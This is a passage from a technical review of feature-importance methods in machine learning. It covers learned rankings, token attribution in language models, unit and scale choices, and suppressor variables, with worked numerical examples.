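A different approach is to train a network to produce the ranking. In an early example, *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, Wojtas and Chen (2020) argued that adding up local rankings may not give the right global one. They trained two networks together, an operator and a selector. The operator learns the prediction task from inputs in which all but a fixed number of features are masked. It also receives the mask, so it can tell a masked feature from one whose value is really zero. The selector receives only the mask and learns to predict how well the operator will do with it.

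Training starts with random masks. Later, it uses a mix of random masks, the selector's current estimate of the best mask, and small variations on that estimate. After training, the selector's gradients estimate how much each chosen feature helps, and sorting the features by these estimates gives the ranking.

Wojtas and Chen tested the method on three synthetic problems with ten inputs each, and it found every relevant input in all five rounds of cross-validation. In one problem, the relevant inputs carried information about the class only in combination. On the handwritten digits three and eight, the operator reached 99.31% accuracy with 85 of the 784 pixels, compared with 99.27% for a network that used all of them.

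This ranking describes the operator, which learned to work with masked inputs. It does not explain an already trained network. The method also ranks only the features in the chosen subset, whose size the analyst must set beforehand.

### Ra-NEM

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, a method that trains a ranking network for an existing model without changing that model. Ra-NEM directly optimizes the area under the insertion curve.

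Let c(k) be the output when only the k highest-ranked features are present, and let d be the number of features. The area is

[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(d)] / d

This area is the average of c(k) when k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to d. A ranking therefore has a large area if its top k features preserve the output well on average across values of k. Training can use a few random values of k instead of computing the whole curve, which would take 50,176 model evaluations for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

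One training step works as follows:

1. The frozen model processes an image, and the ranking network uses the model's internal representations to give every pixel a score a.
2. The algorithm draws a random k and adds random noise g to the scores.
3. It keeps the k pixels with the highest noisy scores and replaces the rest with black, a blurred version of the image or random values.
4. The frozen model processes the masked image. The loss is minus the probability of the class that it predicted for the full image.
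5. The ranking network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss.

The second step adds noise using the "Gumbel top-k trick". Each noise value is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Adding this noise and keeping the k largest sums is equivalent to drawing k pixels one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(a). For example, if two pixels have scores of 1 and 0 and k is 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time. Training therefore sometimes selects pixels that currently rank low. The trick needs only one sort, whereas an older method draws the features in k separate rounds, which is too slow for large k.

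The mask also either includes or excludes each pixel, so a tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the mask unchanged, and the loss has no useful gradient. Ra-NEM runs the model on this binary mask but computes gradients as if the mask were a smooth function of how far each noisy score lies above or below the cutoff.

Møller and colleagues drew six values of k per image. Their error bound implies that estimating the area for one image to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, could take about 730 values. Training can use much rougher estimates because the errors average out over many images. For ResNet50, a standard image network, drawing eight values instead of one improved the final result from 0.520 to 0.617 and lengthened training from about 4 to 16 minutes.

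The main test used 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers. The scores in the table are the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher scores are better. RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, repeatedly masks random parts of the image and records the classifier's output.

| Model | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
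| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |
| Seconds per image | 0.004 | 12.8 | 0.09 |

Ra-NEM scored highest of the nine methods on three of the models and fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on the vision transformer were not significant at the 0.001 level. Ra-NEM is very fast because it predicts the ranking in one pass without checking it against the image, and Møller and colleagues suspect that this is also why it sometimes fails.

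A method trained on these curves should do well on them, but a good score doesn't necessarily prove faithfulness. In a related test, Møller and colleagues removed pixels in ranked order until the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this meant removing 17% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients. When they tried three ways of replacing pixels on ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM stayed first, but the order of the other methods is less certain. RISE beat integrated gradients with all three replacements, the reverse of their order in the table.

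Ra-NEM's scores are ordinal, so only their order carries information. If three pixels score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the first ranks above the second and the second above the third, but the first two do not necessarily differ more in their effect on the output than the last two. The loss depends on which pixels are selected and does not tie a pixel's score to the size of its effect. Møller and colleagues also rescale each image's scores to run from 0 to 1, so some pixel scores 1 even in an image where no single pixel matters much. Averaging the scores, or their squares, over images would therefore not give a meaningful global score.

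### When one ranking is best for every k

A ranking has to use the same order for every subset size k, but the best set of two features might not contain the best single feature. This conflict disappears under a condition Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, which requires that for every k, the best set of k features is contained in the best set of k + 1. The ranking with the largest area then also gives the best subset of every size.

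The table gives an example of what happens otherwise. It lists the model's probability for an image's original class when only some of the image's three regions are visible.

| Visible regions | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0.1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.0 |

The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. The ranking A, B, C has an area of (0.5 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.70, and the ranking B, C, A has an area of 0.67. Maximising the area therefore puts A first, and keeping the top two regions gives 0.6 instead of the 0.9 that B and C would give.

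Monotonicity holds if the output is a sum of separate contributions from the features. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models. When it fails, Ra-NEM still searches for the order that works best on average over all subset sizes. They also argue that any method that presents a single importance map implicitly assumes monotonicity. This is true if readers use the map to choose subsets, but a FIRM ranking, for example, is well defined whether or not the best subsets are nested.

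### Ranking tokens in language models

For a language model, the usual question is which tokens in the prompt led to the next output token. Researchers have proposed many methods for answering it, and comparisons between them depend heavily on the test used. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in a popular test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that assigns higher importance scores keeps more of the text and so appears better. On film reviews, the test kept about 80 words on average with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores also got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089.

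Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They compared eight methods against random scores on two models, Llama and Mistral, and five datasets. No method was clearly best at finding tokens that suffice to preserve the output. The best average was 0.467 on one model, against 0.365 for random scores, and 0.505 on the other, against 0.427. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

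In the opposite test, which removes the important tokens, Huang and Chan's method had the best average on both models. On one model it led only narrowly, scoring 0.520 against 0.517 for the next method and 0.499 for random scores. New methods often score best in the papers that introduce them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for instance, reports the top result for its own method on all five of its measures.

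Models that write out their reasoning create a further problem, because a prompt token may affect the answer only through the text the model generates in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through those generated tokens. On two question-answering datasets and with five underlying attribution methods, this approach beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

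Tan and colleagues studied errors that language models made on four benchmarks covering instruction following, tool use, mathematics and coding. For each error, they located the first wrong token, found an alternative that would have led the model to a correct response, and used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain why the model preferred the wrong token. In one case, the prompt forbade commas and a small model used one anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt did not make a comma less likely in the small model, but it clearly did in a larger model of the same family.

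On average, masking about two top-ranked tokens was enough to stop the model from making its error. In most cases outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues could tell what had gone wrong from the ranking of input tokens alone, but many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. These results cover only failures with a clear wrong token and a workable alternative, which made up 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. People also judged by hand whether a ranking explained an error.

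The parts of a language model are easier to rank globally than its input tokens because an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) is the same component in every prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns one ranking of components for a whole task. As in Ra-NEM, each training step draws a random k and favours the top k components. The others take values from a contrasting prompt with a different answer. The method uses a soft mask instead of added noise, with mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.

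This approach is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so the first mask has the same value everywhere and places the model at one point on the line between the contrasting prompt and the actual one. Averaging the first training step over random k therefore averages gradients along that line. Arora and colleagues prove that the result is a centred form of integrated gradients. Further training improves on this result.

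On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top components keep their normal values. The full model counts as 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the preference is far stronger with only some components intact than with all of them. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that considers only whether the right answer stays ahead and gives more weight to small subsets of components. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

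Their experiments are also relevant to monotonicity. Two older methods learn a separate mask for each subset size, so a smaller set need not lie inside a larger one. The sets they found were still nearly nested, which suggests that a single ranking may lose little for components of this kind.

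## Comparing features with different units, frequencies and numbers of values

Suppose a model's prediction of blood pressure rises by 0.6 for each year of age and by 0.5 for each kilogram of body weight. Whether age matters more than weight depends on how many kilograms count as equivalent to one year, which the model does not specify. Every importance measure therefore uses its own conversion between the units. FIRM, for example, treats a typical difference in age among the people in the data as equivalent to a typical difference in their weight.

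A similar choice arises when one feature is common and another rare, when one has two values and another has fifty, or when one is a single input and another is a group of inputs.

### Standardising by the standard deviation

The most common way to compare features with different units is to measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each. Suppose a linear model has coefficients of 0.6 per year of age and 0.5 per kg of weight. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and weights one of 15 kg, the two features score 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so weight ranks first. If the inputs are independent, these are also the FIRM scores. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the outcome gives the standardised regression coefficients, which rank the features in the same order.

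The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* gives the usual argument for comparing features by their standardized coefficients. If a one-standard-deviation change in x is associated with a change of half a standard deviation in y, and the same change in z is associated with a change of a full standard deviation in y, then z must have the larger effect. Standardizing is also automatic and removes arbitrary units.

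*Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) recommends standardising by default, because the alternative in practice is to compare features in whatever units the data file contains. In a model that predicted rodents in New York apartments, the coefficient was 0.49 for each physical defect in the apartment and 0.51 for an indicator of Hispanic residents. The number of defects varies a good deal, and a change of two standard deviations, or about three defects, has an effect of 1.47, so the raw coefficients misleadingly make the two features look equally important.

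Gelman uses two standard deviations to make numeric inputs comparable with yes-or-no inputs. A yes-or-no input that is "yes" half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations. FIRM avoids this mismatch by using one standard deviation for both kinds of input.

### The case against standardising

King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, gives an invented regression in which each apple eaten per week lowers the yearly number of visits to the doctor by 1.5 and each orange lowers it by 0.25. Apples have the larger effect per fruit. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent on apples prevents three visits and a dollar spent on oranges prevents five. Both comparisons make sense because they use a common unit. King then adds a third variable, the patient's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10,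 which can't be converted into fruit or money. King argues that standardising cannot help here, because it adds no information about how the variables compare.

King's more serious objection is that a standardised coefficient mixes the strength of a relationship with the spread of the feature in the sample. For example, if x takes the values 2, 4 and 4, and y takes the values 5, 5 and 6, the slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. Adding a fourth observation, with x = 20 and y = 9.5, leaves the slope unchanged but raises the standardised coefficient to 0.98. The FIRM of x for the fitted line rises even more, by a factor of over seven, because FIRM does not divide by the spread of the outcome.

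A change in a feature's spread can also reorder features. If a second clinic uses the blood pressure model for patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years instead of 10, age scores 10.8 and weight still scores 7.5, so the ranking reverses although the model is the same.

Epidemiologists made this objection too. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect. An epidemiologist usually wants to know what an exposure does to a person, and that effect does not depend on how much the exposure varies among the other people in the study.

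King allowed two exceptions. An analyst might standardise a single control variable whose units are hard to interpret, and the standard deviation may be the most natural unit for some psychological scales. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (King, 1991), King also accepted qualifications by Robert Luskin, who had explained how to get some useful information from standardised coefficients.

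How much these objections to FIRM matter depends on the question. FIRM is the wrong measure for a doctor who wants to know what losing 10 kg would do to a patient's predicted blood pressure, because the spread of weights in the clinic is irrelevant to that question. The spread does help explain why predictions differ between the clinic's patients, since a feature that hardly varies cannot explain much of the difference, however large its coefficient. But an analyst who uses FIRM for this purpose has to recalculate the ranking for each new population.

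A different objection, from Bring (1994), is that a regression coefficient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, but the ordinary standard deviation describes how much the feature varies when the others vary too. Bring proposed scaling the coefficient by the standard deviation that remains when the other features are fixed. For a linear model with Gaussian features, this ranks features in the same order as the total-effect index, so a minor independent feature can again rank above strongly correlated ones.

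*Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a derivation based on Bring's article, proves that Bring's correction ranks features in the same order as their t-statistics (each coefficient divided by its standard error). Grömping notes that t-statistics give the same order as the loss of explained variance when each feature is removed. The correction therefore changes the question to how much explained variance each feature adds to that of the others.

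### Relevant ranges and levels

Another option is to choose the comparison in advance. Grace, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying relative importance*, propose replacing the standard deviation with a "relevant range" that the user defines for each feature. They found that standard deviations introduced substantial bias when the features were not normally distributed. Gelman lists a similar option, for example comparing a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old, or people at the 25th percentile of income with people at the 75th.

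For the blood pressure model, an analyst might compare ages 40 and 70 and weights of 60 and 100 kg. Age then scores 0.6 × 30 = 18 and weight 0.5 × 40 = 20. These scores stay the same when the model is used at another clinic, and a reader can see what they compare. However, they depend on the values the analyst chooses. Extending the age range to 75 would raise age's score to 21 and put it first. If a feature's effect is curved, the average prediction can also be the same at both ends of the range but vary between them, so the analyst should look at the whole curve.

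Achen, whose work Grömping reviews, distinguished "level importance" from the effect of a unit change and the effect of a typical difference. Level importance is a feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's average value, which shows how much the feature contributes to the average level of the outcome. It requires a scale with a meaningful zero, so it works for weight in kilograms but not for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where switching between the two scales changes the result.

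The table shows all of these comparisons for the blood pressure model, with an average age of 50 and an average weight of 75 kg.

| Comparison | Age | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One year and one kilogram | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One standard deviation, first clinic | 6 | 7.5 |
| One standard deviation, second clinic | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Ages 40 to 70, weights 60 to 100 kg | 18 | 20 |
| Average level | 30 | 37.5 |

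Permutation importance also does not depend on a feature's units. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) uses a version of it to study how often US Supreme Court justices interrupt advocates. The regression coefficients for an advocate's gender and years of experience are not comparable because their units differ, but the errors caused by shuffling these variables are in the same unit. Vebman could therefore rank each justice's reliance on gender, experience and agreement with the advocate.

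Shuffling a feature's values solves the problem of units but not of spread. If the advocates before one court have similar experience, shuffling it changes little. Vebman counts this as an advantage, because a variable with a large effect on an unusual case may matter little in a typical one.

### Shares of explained variance

Some analysts divide the explained variance among the features, so that the importance scores are percentages that add up to 100%. If the features are independent, each feature's contribution is the square of its standardised score. In the first clinic, age contributes 6² = 36 units of variance and weight 7.5² = 56.25, or 39% and 61%. In the second clinic, age contributes 67%. Shares therefore depend on the sample as much as standardised coefficients do. Squaring also exaggerates differences between features. In the first clinic, weight's standardised score is 1.25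 times that of age, but its share is 1.56 times as large.

When features are correlated, the explained variance that a feature adds depends on which features are already in the model. The Shapley split of the variance averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Grömping calls this method LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. PMVD also averages over all orders but gives more weight to those in which the early features explain a lot. Feldman designed these weights so that a feature with a coefficient of zero gets no share.

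A third method multiplies each feature's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. These products always add up to the explained variance but can be negative. The table shows the results for s = x₁ − 0.5x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times correlation | 157% | −57% |
| LMG | 70% | 30% |
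| PMVD | 80% | 20% |

The methods are derived from conflicting sets of requirements. PMVD meets the requirement that a feature with a coefficient of zero gets zero importance, while LMG does not. Grömping argues that this requirement is not necessarily desirable when the causal structure is unknown, because such a feature may still affect the outcome through another feature in the model.

In an analysis of historical fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, Grömping found that every method except an order-dependent one ranked education first among five features. Most ranked army examination results second, but the shares of importance they assigned differed greatly. For example, PMVD gave education a much larger share than LMG did. Grömping recommends LMG as current best practice but predicts that researchers will never agree on a single way to divide importance among correlated features.

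### Rare and common features

One yes-or-no feature may be much rarer than another, which makes the two harder to compare even though both go from "no" to "yes". Vebman treats the coefficients of two yes-or-no variables as directly comparable.

Suppose that a disease-risk model gives carriers of a rare gene variant an average score 2 points higher than non-carriers, and that 1% of patients carry it. A common variant, which half of the patients carry, goes with a difference of 0.5. The formula for binary features gives a FIRM of

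2 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.199

for the rare variant and 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 for the common one. The POIM score for presence compares carriers with the average patient instead. It is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for the rare variant and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the common one.

| Measure | Rare variant | Common variant |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers minus non-carriers | 2 | 0.5 |
| POIM score for presence | 1.98 | 0.25 |
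| FIRM | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| Average absolute deviation | 0.040 | 0.25 |

The rare variant ranks first by POIM and second by FIRM, and both rankings are correct because the two scores measure different things. A doctor who has just found a variant in a patient can use POIM to see how far it moves that patient's score from the average. A health service can use FIRM to see which variant accounts for more of the variation in scores among all its patients. Among 10,000 patients, the rare variant raises the scores of 100 by 2 points each, and the common variant raises the scores of 5,000 by half a point each.

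The choice of average also affects the comparison. The last row of the table averages each patient's distance from the overall average without squaring it, so large, rare deviations count for less than in FIRM. The common variant scores 1.3 times as high as the rare one under FIRM, and 6.3 times as high under the absolute average. The usual global SHAP score is also an absolute average, so it also tends to rank rare features lower than FIRM does.

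The FIRM ranking would reverse if slightly more patients carried the rare variant, since the two variants tie at a frequency of about 1.6%. In a specialist clinic where 5% of patients carry the rare variant, its FIRM is 0.44 and it ranks first. King's objection to standardised coefficients therefore also applies to frequencies.

Gelman's software offers the same choice. By default, it leaves yes-or-no inputs unscaled, so the two variants would have coefficients of 2 and 0.5 in a model with independent inputs. Rescaling every input gives 0.40 and 0.50, the same order as FIRM. Gelman notes that comparing "yes" with "no" could overstate the importance of a feature that few people have, but regards neither automatic rule as a full solution.

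### Features with many values

A feature can rank high simply because it has many values. The extreme example is a feature that identifies each case, such as a patient number. Anyone who knows the patient number can look up the score, so Q reaches its maximum, the standard deviation of s, even if the model never received the patient number.

Merging a feature's values cannot raise its FIRM, so region can never rank above full postcode, even with unlimited data. Postcodes are not necessarily more useful to someone trying to understand the model. An analyst who wants to compare geography with age should consider how the level of detail affects FIRM when choosing it for each feature.

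Limited data adds an upward bias. Suppose that a feature has nothing to do with the score and divides n cases into L groups. The true group averages are all equal, but the sample averages differ by chance. On average, the groups seem to explain a share of

(L − 1)/(n − 1)

of the score's variance. The square root of this share gives the approximate size of the estimated Q, in standard deviations of s. The table shows the results for 500 cases.

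| Values of an irrelevant feature | Share of variance | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.045 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 9.8% | 0.31 |
| 250 | 49.9% | 0.71 |
| 500 | 100% | 1 |

A binary feature that really accounts for 5% of the variance has a Q of 0.22 and would usually rank below an irrelevant feature with 50 values.

There are several ways to reduce this bias:

- **Correct the share.** Replace the observed share R with 1 − (1 − R)(n − 1)/(n − L), the formula for adjusted R² in regression. An observed share of 9.8% for 50 values becomes 0.
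- **Shuffle the feature.** Shuffle the feature's column many times, recalculate Q each time, and compare the real Q with the results. If the scores are roughly normal, about 95% of the shuffled values for 50 groups fall between 0.25 and 0.37, so a real Q of 0.31 would be unremarkable.
- **Score more inputs.** The analyst can run the model on additional unlabelled examples. It takes about 4,900 cases to bring the irrelevant feature with 50 values down to 0.1, and about 24,500 to bring it down to 0.045.
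- **Fit a line.** This is the method that Zien and colleagues recommend for scarce data. An irrelevant numeric feature then gets about 0.045 with 500 cases, however many values it has. It does not work for unordered categories such as postcodes.

Another approach, suggested by Zien and colleagues, is to replace a categorical feature with binary indicators, one for each category or, for ordered values, one for each cut-off. This removes the difference in the number of values but also splits the feature's importance among the indicators. Suppose that four equally common regions have average scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The FIRM of the region is 2.24, but the indicators for the four regions have FIRMs of only 1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 1.73 in absolute value. Another feature with a FIRM of 2 would rank below the region but above all of its indicators.

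### The same bias in decision trees

Tree-based models have a similar bias in their built-in importance scores, which add up the improvements from each feature's splits. A decision tree repeatedly divides the data in two, choosing the feature and cut-off that best separate the target values. A feature with more values can be split in more ways, and the best of many useless splits will look better by chance than a single useless split. A yes-or-no feature can be split in only one way, compared with 499 ways for a numeric feature with 500 distinct values and 524,287 for an unordered feature with 20 categories.

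Strobl and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using one continuous feature and four categorical features that had between two and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the target, the built-in scores of ordinary random forests still favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance did not favour them on average, but its values varied more for features with many categories, so such a feature could rank first in a single analysis.

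They proposed choosing the splitting feature with a significance test that accounts for the number of possible splits, and only then searching for the best cut-off. Grömping calls the resulting models conditional inference forests. They also proposed training each tree on a random subset of the data drawn without replacement. The usual method draws with replacement, so some examples appear several times, and these repeats create artificial associations that favour features with many categories.

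The bias in FIRM can make the estimate too high for a feature that the model ignores, whereas the bias in trees affects the model itself, because the search for splits may lead the finished tree to use an irrelevant feature. Correcting the FIRM estimate does not remove that reliance, and should not, since FIRM describes the model. Permutation importance on new data measures how much worse the predictions get when a feature is shuffled. An irrelevant feature that is independent of the others therefore has an expected importance of zero, even if the model uses it, because shuffling it makes the predictions no worse on average.

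### Groups and single features

Analysts often compare groups of features, such as all the readings from one medical device. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, show how much the size of a group can matter. They generated data with the target

y = 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2x₇ + noise

where every input was independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first group contained x₁ to x₆, two of which mattered, and the second contained x₇ and x₈, one of which mattered. They trained a random forest and calculated a Shapley value for each group, using the rise in error under shuffling to measure its contribution. The first group was about twice as important as the second.

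Some researchers divide a group's importance by the number of features in it. Gregorutti and colleagues, whose work Au and colleagues discuss, argued that if two groups have equal scores, one would prefer the smaller. In this example, dividing the first group's score by six and the second's by two reverses the ranking. A hospital that pays for each measurement might prefer the second group. But if it can collect only one group and both cost the same, dividing by group size would lead to the wrong choice, because the first group contains more information.

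Even the factor of two depends on the measure. In the true formula, each input that matters has a FIRM of 0.58. Treating all the values in a group as one feature gives a FIRM of 0.82 for the first group and 0.58 for the second, a ratio of 1.4, but the ratio of the variances is 2. A claim that one group is "twice as important" as another is therefore incomplete without the scale (standard deviation or variance).

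Estimating a separate average for every combination of six continuous inputs would again give the maximum Q. Shuffling the whole group together, as Au and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

In another simulation, Au and colleagues gave three groups of ten features the same formula but different correlations within each group. The less correlated groups received lower scores. With a random forest, the least correlated group was on average less than half as important as the most correlated one under the permutation-based methods. Au and colleagues consider this an artefact because the groups have the same true influence. The groups do have the same coefficients, but part of the difference in scores may reflect how much each group moves the target. The formula includes the terms −4x₅ and −6x₇, which reinforce each other when the two inputs rise together. If each input has variance 1, the combined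 variance of these terms is 52 when the inputs are independent and approaches 100 when they are nearly identical.

### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Converting a classifier's log-odds into probabilities can change the relative importance of its features, as an earlier example showed. Converting the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can change it again.

In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied a model whose log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features. They simulated one million cases, calculated Shapley values for each output, and summed the absolute values. The table shows the ratio of the first feature's importance to the second's when the average log-odds were zero.

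| Standard deviations of the two features | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| 500 and 100 | 5.00 | 6.28 | 6.26 |

When both features vary little, the probabilities stay close to one half, where they are almost linear in the log-odds, so the ratio stays at 5. When the features vary widely, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the results match those for the decision. In between, the stronger feature often pushes the probability close to 0 or 1, where the weaker feature can hardly change it, so the stronger feature's relative importance increases.

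FIRM changes in the same direction, but by less. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratio of the two FIRM scores is 5 for log-odds, about 5.5 for probabilities and about 5.8 for decisions. The ranking stays the same in these examples. In the earlier example of a rare feature with a very large effect, the leading feature instead lost importance on the probability scale, and the ranking reversed. The direction of the change therefore depends on how each feature is distributed.

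Explanations of single predictions change more often. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, Kumar and Chandran found that the most important feature differed between log-odds and probabilities in 3.5% of cases, and between log-odds and decisions in 7.0%. When the average log-odds were 1 instead of 0, these figures rose to 5.5% and 10.8%. With average log-odds of 0, the sign of at least one feature's contribution differed between log-odds and decisions in 21.6% of cases.

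They illustrate one such disagreement with the example of a bank that accepts an application if the probability is above one half. Both features add 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds, so they are equally important on that scale. But the first feature's contribution varies widely among applicants, while the second rarely changes the log-odds by more than 0.1. The bank can therefore be almost sure that it will accept the application if it knows only that the first feature adds 0.1, but not if it knows only the value of the second. This makes the first feature much more important for the decision.

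In regression with a yes-or-no outcome, a related choice is how to standardise. Grace and colleagues compare a method that assumes a continuous tendency behind the outcome with one that uses only the observed outcomes. The second method consistently gave weaker effects in their simulations.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the user relies on. A bank that estimates its losses from defaults should explain the probability, and one that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision. A disadvantage of explaining the decision is that two applicants with almost identical features can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and receive very different importance scores.

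## Correlated features: importance to the model and association with the target

Permutation importance, partial dependence and the usual version of SHAP ignore correlation between inputs, while FIRM takes it into account. A feature can therefore have some importance under one approach and none under the other. This difference is clearest for features that help a model predict but carry no information about the target on their own.

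### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature with no statistical association with the target that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues gave a minimal example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. The target z is −1 or 1, and the model has two inputs that share the same noise:

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

x₂ alone predicts z no better than guessing, but x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. If z and the noise each have a variance of 1, shuffling x₂ raises the squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4. Both the weight and the increase in error make x₂ look important, even though it is unrelated to the target.

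Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A model given a patient's age can then correct the blood pressure reading for it, which makes age a suppressor. In photographs, patches of background can similarly let a model correct for lighting, because they show how bright it was.

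In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) show how such a feature can appear to have an effect of its own. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to what they eat for breakfast. But for a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if the carbohydrate intake was 30 and under 2% if it was 90, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values computed from these probabilities therefore make it look as if eating more carbohydrates at one breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes.

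### A worked example

Wilming and colleagues analysed a version of the minimal example in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, where c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5.

The best classifier uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtracts that estimate, (cs₁/s₂)x₂ or about 1.01x₂, from x₁. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂. Adding the suppressor, x₂, raises the best classifier's accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

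FIRM nevertheless gives x₂ a score of exactly 0. Writing α for the weight of x₁, the conditional expected score is

q₂(t) = α E[x₁ | x₂ = t] − α(cs₁/s₂)t = α(cs₁/s₂)t − α(cs₁/s₂)t = 0

The average score is the same for every value of x₂, so its standard deviation is 0. The model subtracts the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂, and the remainder is independent of x₂.

The table compares FIRM with other measures. SHAP gives each feature a value for each prediction, so the table shows the root mean square of these values over all inputs. The "pattern", which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 as a replacement for a linear model's weights, is the covariance of each feature with the model's output.

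| Measure | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to 0 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of partial dependence | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| SHAP with marginal averages | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| SHAP with conditional averages | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

SHAP with conditional averages still assigns importance to the suppressor, x₂, so conditional averaging alone does not guarantee zero importance. This version of SHAP compares the score when both inputs are known with the expected score when only x₁ is known, and also knowing x₂ changes the expected score.

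Several other methods also assign importance to x₂. LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores around one input and approximately recovers the weights. Integrated gradients also depend on the weights. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would alter the decision. For an input of (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.51, 0.50), so x₂ changes about as much as x₁.

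Whether FIRM assigns x₂ zero importance depends on the model, however. Suppose a simpler model uses only x₁, so that s = x₁. Its score still contains the noise, which is correlated with x₂. The FIRM of x₂ is then cs₁ = 0.72, compared with 1.34 for x₁, even though the model does not use x₂ and x₂ has no association with the target. The pattern has the same problem. Computing FIRM from the true labels instead of the scores avoids this problem, because the average label is the same for every value of a feature that is independent of the target.

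### The argument for association

Haufe and colleagues call their requirement the statistical association property. A measure has this property if a nonzero score for a feature always means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. The requirement runs in one direction only, so a feature can be associated with the target and still get a score of zero. Their argument for it has three premises:

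1. People use importance scores to check models against expert knowledge, to discover scientific relationships, and to decide what to change in the world.
2. Each of these uses assumes that the features with high scores are associated with the target.
3. Many popular measures give high scores to features that are not.

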